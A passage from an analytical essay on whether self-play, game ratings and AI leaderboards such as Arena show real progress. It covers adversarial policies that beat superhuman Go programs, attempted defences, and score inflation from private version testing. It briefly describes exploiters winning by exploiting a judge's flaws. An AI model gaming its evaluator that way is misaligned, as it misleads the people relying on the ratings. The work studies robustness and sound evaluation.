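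Human games offer some independent support. Li, Xiong and colleagues (*JiangJun*, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found a spinning-top pattern, with cycles concentrated at middle Elo ratings.

It is unclear whether open-ended writing has this shape. In the Chatbot Arena data described earlier, the cycle was among three low-ranked models, which is consistent with it. But when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its verdicts were most often intransitive among closely matched models, and models near the top of a ranking are usually closely matched.

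The reasons for expecting a narrow top also apply less well to writing, because a language model can't adapt to its rival's answer as a Go player can to an opponent's moves. When each model gives one answer, the preference game has a single step, like rock-paper-scissors. The players can't exchange any information, so the theorem on long cycles implies nothing new here. Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, may be a closer comparison. Czarnecki and colleagues found that its clusters keep growing towards the top. An answer also has to divide limited space between detail, examples and caveats. Once the obvious mistakes are gone, the judge may be choosing between qualities that no single answer can combine, as May's students did with their imaginary partners. A narrow top is more plausible for mathematics or programming,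 where an answer can simply be correct.

### Go programs with a hidden weakness

Go itself has a large cycle involving its strongest players. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat it. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversaries won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

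The adversary lured KataGo into serious blunders, but it did not play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. Human experts also learned the trick and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that play becomes more transitive as skill grows. It rules out a strict version of that idea, in which every strong player beats every weak one. If a table contained only KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, Nash clustering would put all three in the top cluster. A milder version, in which cycles are rare among good all-round players, may still be true. But that would do little to reassure anyone relying on a rating, because KataGo's rating fairly summarized its results against ordinary opponents without showing that a player who loses to amateurs could beat it almost every time.

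Attempts to repair the weakness have had only partial success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the original attack | Never lost to the original adversary | A retrained adversary won up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer adversaries | Usually beat all the earlier adversaries | A separately trained adversary won 81% |
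| A different type of neural network | Still lost to the same kind of attack | – |

The second defence is the most instructive for self-play. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, so the results looked like steady progress. Yet an adversary trained with less than 5% of the final defender's training computation won 81% of games against it. The training had some effect, because the final defender was harder to beat when it searched more deeply. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that trains only against opponents that play as it does may never learn to handle a different kind of opponent.

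### What a leaderboard rating can support

Public leaderboards avoid one problem of self-play because they compare each model with many unrelated models. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's ratings, Claude Fable 5 led in early September with 1507 ± 5 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4. The two models are tied because the difference is within the margins of error, even with almost 100,000 votes combined.

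A large gap in rank can also reflect a small difference in preference. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 reported 1527 points for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 1488 for Kimi K3 in 22nd place. On the Elo scale, a 39-point lead means voters would choose the leader's answer over Kimi K3's about 56% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another.

A model's rank can also change while the model stays the same. Kimi K3 was 12th in September with 1489 points, then dropped ten places while losing only one point. Its stable rating suggests that the scale did not drift much over those weeks, so the 20-point rise in the top score, from 1507 to 1527, probably reflects a real gain in voters' preferences. That rise corresponds to a win rate of about 53% over the September leader.

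A newer version can even rate below older ones. In mid-November, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.8 in 27th place with 1482 points, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both in the top eight. The gap implies that voters would choose the older models about 53% of the time. This doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was less capable, because the rating measures voters' preferences on their own prompts, many of which may not test what its developer had improved.

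### Picking the best of many entries

A rating also depends on how a developer chose the model it entered. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million Arena votes and found that some companies had tested many private versions before releasing one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

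Choosing the highest of several ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating $\hat r_k$ contains some luck, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat r_k]$$

If rating errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated of 10 identical models will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of 27 by about 2. If each rating has a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest-rated of 27 gains roughly 10 points from luck.

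Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, reporting about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures come from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees with the calculation above. It also pointed out that this bias disappears as new votes come in.

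Arena is right about luck, but luck is only part of the effect. If the private versions differ, the developer also finds the one that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes will not remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues tested both cases. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margins of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, which is harder to attribute to chance.

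Whether this kind of selection is a fault depends on what the rating is for. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot to talk to, but the selection is a problem for anyone who reads the rating as a measure of general ability, or who compares a company that tested 27 versions with one that tested only one. Llama 4 showed how much a model's rating can differ from its general ability. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference.

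Access to Arena's data may widen the gap further. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but it gives no reason to think the gain would be zero.

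Some of the rules have since changed. Under the May 2025 policy of LMArena (2025), now called Arena, a score was provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that 205 of 243 models had been quietly retired.

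Their two main proposals were to publish every private score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. New votes correct for luck, but readers can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

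### What a claim of progress needs

Each of the failures above calls for a different kind of evidence:

| Evidence | False claim it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Cross-play table of all checkpoints | "Each version beat the last, so the latest is the best" |
| Fixed outside opponents | "It beats all its earlier versions, so it has improved in general" |
| Newly trained exploiters | "It has a high rating, so it is hard to beat" |
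| A judge not used in training | "The judge prefers its answers, so they are better" |
| Tasks with checkable answers | "Several judges approve of its answers, so they are correct" |

A cross-play table has to include the oldest versions, since a cycling model would start losing to them. Nash averaging can summarise the table without duplicate checkpoints distorting the ratings, but it can't reveal a weakness that every checkpoint shares.

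Outside opponents help reveal weaknesses that the models in a run share, if there are several opponents and they stay the same throughout the run. Rankings on AlpacaEval changed with the choice of baseline, and in the Exploding Kittens leagues an agent's rank within the league was almost no help in predicting its results against language models.

Exploiters should be new to the program being tested, because the Go defenders did well against the adversaries they had trained with. A report should also state how much computation the exploiters used, since a search may fail only because it was too short. In the xiangqi study, Li and colleagues trained an exploiter against each of two programs. The exploiters won 8.4% of games against the program trained with a population of opponents and 25.5% against the program trained by ordinary self-play. This suggests that the first program is harder to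 beat, but neither exploiter won half its games, so neither result establishes a weakness. With language models, someone also has to read the winning answers, because the exploiter may have won by exploiting flaws in the judge rather than in the model.

Developers should not use the outside judge to choose the final checkpoint either, because that repeats the leaderboard's selection problem on a smaller scale. If 42 checkpoints were equally good and the errors in their measured win rates were independent, picking the one that scored best on 805 prompts could add almost four percentage points to its win rate by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

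Checkable tasks cover only part of what people use language models for, and a model can get better at mathematics while its essays get worse. But results on these tasks don't depend on anyone's preferences, and the tasks take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. If accuracy falls while the judge's scores rise, as happened in the experiments with small mathematics models, the developer can stop the run before paying human raters.
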